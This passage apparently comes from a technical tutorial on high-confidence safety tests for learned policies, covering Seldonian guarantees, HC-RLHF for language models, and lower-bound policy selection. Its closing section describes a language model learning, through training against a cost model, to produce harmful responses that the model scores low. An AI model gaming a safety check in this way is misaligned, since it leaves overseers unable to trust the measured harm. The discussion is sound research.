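The same procedure works for requirements other than a minimum return. Chittepu and colleagues use a general definition from *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, an article by Thomas and five co-authors that appeared in *Science* in 2019. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a solution behaves unacceptably, together with a delta. A Seldonian algorithm must then guarantee, for the solution it returns,

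Pr(g(solution) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − delta

For the safety test on returns, g is the required level minus V. A user could instead define g as the difference in error rates between two groups of patients, minus the largest difference the user will accept. The probability applies to the whole process of collecting data, searching and testing. The user does not need to know how the algorithm works.

"No Solution Found" counts as acceptable by definition, with g set to 0. This makes the guarantee achievable with any amount of data, but it assumes the user has a safe alternative, which a clinic lacks if its present treatment is harming patients.

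### A safety test for language models

Chittepu and colleagues applied this framework to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. In their method, HC-RLHF, people compare pairs of responses. One set of comparisons trains a reward model that scores helpfulness, and a separate set trains a cost model that scores harmfulness. The method then trains the language model to earn high rewards while keeping its average cost below a threshold.

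During training, the method overstates the cost by adding a multiple of its standard deviation, so that the candidate is more likely to pass the final test. This multiple is larger than an ordinary t-test would use because training compares many versions of the model on the same prompts and tends to find one whose measured cost is too low by chance.

The final test uses 4,000 separate prompts and delta = 0.1. Because high costs are bad, the test adds the t-test penalty to the average cost, instead of subtracting it, to get an upper bound. The candidate passes if this bound is at or below the threshold. The candidate generates the responses itself, so the test needs no importance weights. The proof depends on this, because responses from another model would give a biased estimate.

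Without importance weights, the penalty is small. The t-test adds about 0.020 standard deviations to the average cost. Hoeffding's inequality would add 0.017 times the range of possible costs. If the standard deviation is a tenth of that range, this is eight times the t-test's penalty.

The experiments used the language models Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. To measure the failure rate, Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times with the smallest model and training sets of 1,000 prompts. All 30 candidates passed the test, and all were safe when checked on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent runs would contain no failures only about 4% of the time. However, the training sets were resamples of the same data, so the runs were not fully independent. The runs also didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe candidate, because all the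 candidates were safe.

Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the average cost during training but has no final test. The experiment used LLaMA3.2-3B, 72,000 training prompts and increasingly strict thresholds.

| Threshold | Safe RLHF | HC-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Safe |
| −4 | Safe | Safe |
| −7 | Safe | Safe |
| −9 | Unsafe | Safe |
| −12 | Unsafe | Safe |

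Each entry comes from a single run, so the table shows that the earlier method can miss a strict threshold, but not how often either method misses one.

GPT-4o mini also compared responses from the two LLaMA models on 100 new prompts. It judged the HC-RLHF response more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It judged the HC-RLHF response less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. If the models were equally harmless, chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar.

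### Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound

Sometimes a team must choose one of several policies, with no old policy to fall back on. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate favours policies with little data behind them.

Suppose 60% of 5,000 patients recovered on one drug, and doctors tried ten other drugs on three patients each. If each of the ten has a true recovery rate of 40%, there is about a 99% chance that two or more of the three patients recovered on at least one of them. Choosing the drug with the highest observed recovery rate would then mean choosing an inferior drug. Choosing the drug with the highest Hoeffding lower bound, at a total delta of 0.05, avoids this mistake because the well-tested drug has a lower bound of 0.577, while a drug on which all three patients recovered has a lower bound of 0.052.

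Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a short proof of why this rule works. Suppose every policy's lower bound L is at or below its true value V. Let "best" be the policy with the highest true value and "chosen" the one with the highest lower bound. Then

V(best) − V(chosen) ≤ V(best) − L(chosen) ≤ V(best) − L(best)

The first step holds because L(chosen) is at most V(chosen), and the second because no policy has a higher lower bound than the chosen one. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the lower bound underestimates the best policy's value. Adding a thousand badly measured policies to the list increases this amount only because a union bound over more policies makes every penalty slightly larger.

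If the log contains little information about the best policy, the limit is weak. But the same two steps work with any other policy in place of the best one, so the chosen policy cannot be much worse than any policy whose value we can estimate well from the log.

The rule can also replace the data split. If the M bounds all hold at once with probability 1 − delta, the chosen policy's bound is valid even though the team chose that policy because its bound was the highest. The team can then deploy the policy only if its bound meets the required level. This guarantee fails if each policy's bound uses the full delta.

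In long episodes, importance weights make the penalty enormous for any policy that differs much from the old one, so the rule mostly chooses policies close to the old one. Jiang and Xie show how wasteful this can be using a problem with one state and two actions. A policy that picks at random produces plenty of data on both actions, but the weight for a policy that always chooses the same action still doubles with every step. They therefore describe bounds that use estimates of the long-term reward from each state and action. These bounds avoid the product of ratios, but they require the chosen family of functions to represent certain quantities accurately, which an analyst cannot fully check from the log.

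### Recent results on selection

Ryu and colleagues apply the rule with the betting bound described earlier. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2 × delta, the loss from choosing among M policies is at most the larger of

√(48σ²F/n) and 12 × V(best) × F/n

where σ² is the variance of the best policy's weighted returns and F = ln(√(π(n + 1)) × M²/delta²). The limit depends on the variance of only one policy.

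The constants are large, however. With 48 policies, 2,000 records, a variance of 1.2 and delta = 0.05, the formula limits the loss to 0.72, which is a weak guarantee when returns lie between 0 and 1. A sharper version of the theorem would require about 24,000 records in this case.

The selection test described earlier is better evidence for the method's practical value. It used 48 policies, from six learning methods with eight settings each, to imitate an analyst who tries many options and then has to pick one. The betting bound did not always have the highest average improvement. On the full version of one dataset, its choices improved on the baseline by an average of 16.4%, and those of logarithmic smoothing by 17.8%, a difference within statistical error.

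Doctors may prefer a treatment that is slightly less effective on average but has fewer severe side effects. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) extends the rule to such preferences in one-step problems. The method estimates the whole distribution of returns under each policy, from which the analyst can compute the average, the variance, or the average over the worst 10% of outcomes.

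Suppose the estimated distribution function is within R of the true one everywhere, and an error of R changes the chosen measure by at most K × R. For returns between 0 and 1, K is 1 for the average and 10 for the average over the worst 10%. Subtracting K × R from the estimated measure gives a lower bound on the true measure. Wan and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest lower bound falls short of the best policy by at most 2 × K × R, where R is the error limit for the best policy alone.

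The method also handles missing support. If the behaviour policy never takes the candidate's action in 10% of the logged situations, R increases by 0.1. Some earlier methods impose an infinite penalty in this case, which rules out the candidate.

The error shrinks at the rate 1/√n, as it does for average returns, and Wan and colleagues prove that no method has a better worst-case rate. But the bound can still be too loose to use with a small log. With five equally likely actions, delta = 0.05 and even a very simple class of policies, their formula gives an R of about 1.8 for 2,000 records, which is uninformative because an error in a distribution function cannot exceed 1. Reducing R to 0.1 would take about 900,000 records, and limiting the error in the average over the worst 10% to 0.1 would take over 100 million. The main text has no experiments, so it is unclear how much better the method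 does in practice than these limits suggest.

### The objection that good policies fail

A policy can be much better than the old one and still fail the safety test. The table gives the approximate chance of passing in the worked example, which uses 1,600 test records, a variance of 1.2 and a required level of 0.45.

| True value of the candidate | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
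| Just below 0.45 | Almost 0% | 0.01% | 5% |
| 0.50 | Below 0.1% | 3% | 57% |
| 0.55 | 3% | 48% | 98% |
| 0.62 | 73% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A clinic using the Hoeffding bound would almost always reject a policy with an expected return of 0.55, and the average return would be 0.10 lower for the patients it treats in the meantime.

Part of this loss is avoidable. The Hoeffding bound's looseness causes most of the rejections of a policy worth 0.62, and the empirical Bernstein bound removes nearly all of them with an equally strict guarantee. Better candidate selection also helps, as the drop from 900 to 400 trajectories in mountain car shows. So does more data. With a log of about 4,700 records, split in the same way, the Hoeffding test would have an even chance of approving the policy worth 0.55.

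The test limits the chance of approving a bad policy to delta but does not limit the chance of rejecting a good one, so whether it is suitable depends on a judgement about which error is worse. It suits a clinic with an effective treatment and a risky alternative, but not one whose present treatment fails most patients, because keeping that treatment also leads to deaths. Such a clinic can choose a larger delta or a lower required level, as long as it does so before seeing the results.

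### The objection that the return leaves out some harms

The guarantee covers only what the return measures. If the return for a diabetes treatment records blood glucose but not kidney damage, a policy that controls glucose but harms the kidneys can pass with a high bound. Collecting more data on the same return would make the clinic more confident in the policy without accounting for the kidney damage.

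The clinic can add a separate requirement for each harm it can measure and approve a policy only if it passes every test. Each test can use the full delta, because a policy that causes too much kidney damage must still pass the kidney test, and the chance of that is at most delta. Each extra test makes it harder for a good policy to be approved, especially when the requirement concerns a small group. If 160 of the 1,600 test records come from elderly patients, the Hoeffding penalty for that group is 0.48 instead of 0.153.

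Separate requirements do not help with harms that nobody recorded or that the measurement gets wrong. In HC-RLHF, the test limits the average score from a cost model, and the guarantee covers harm to people only as far as that score reflects it. There are three reasons for doubt:

- The language model trains against the same cost model that later tests it. If the cost model gives low scores to a certain kind of harmful response, training can teach the language model to produce it, and new prompts will not expose the mistake. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with reward models, where the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls.

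- The cost model learns only from comparisons, which depend on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well, so they do not determine what a threshold of 0 means. Safe RLHF uses extra training terms to push harmful and harmless responses apart, and HC-RLHF leaves these out.

- An average can hide extremes. If 1% of responses have a cost of 50 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is −0.49, which is below a threshold of 0.

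Human judges could address much of this by labelling the candidate's responses to the test prompts as harmful or not. With 4,000 labels and delta = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the true share of responses that judges call harmful at 1.7 percentage points above the observed share. The labels would cost more than automatic scores, and the judges could still miss harms that appear only after someone acts on a response.
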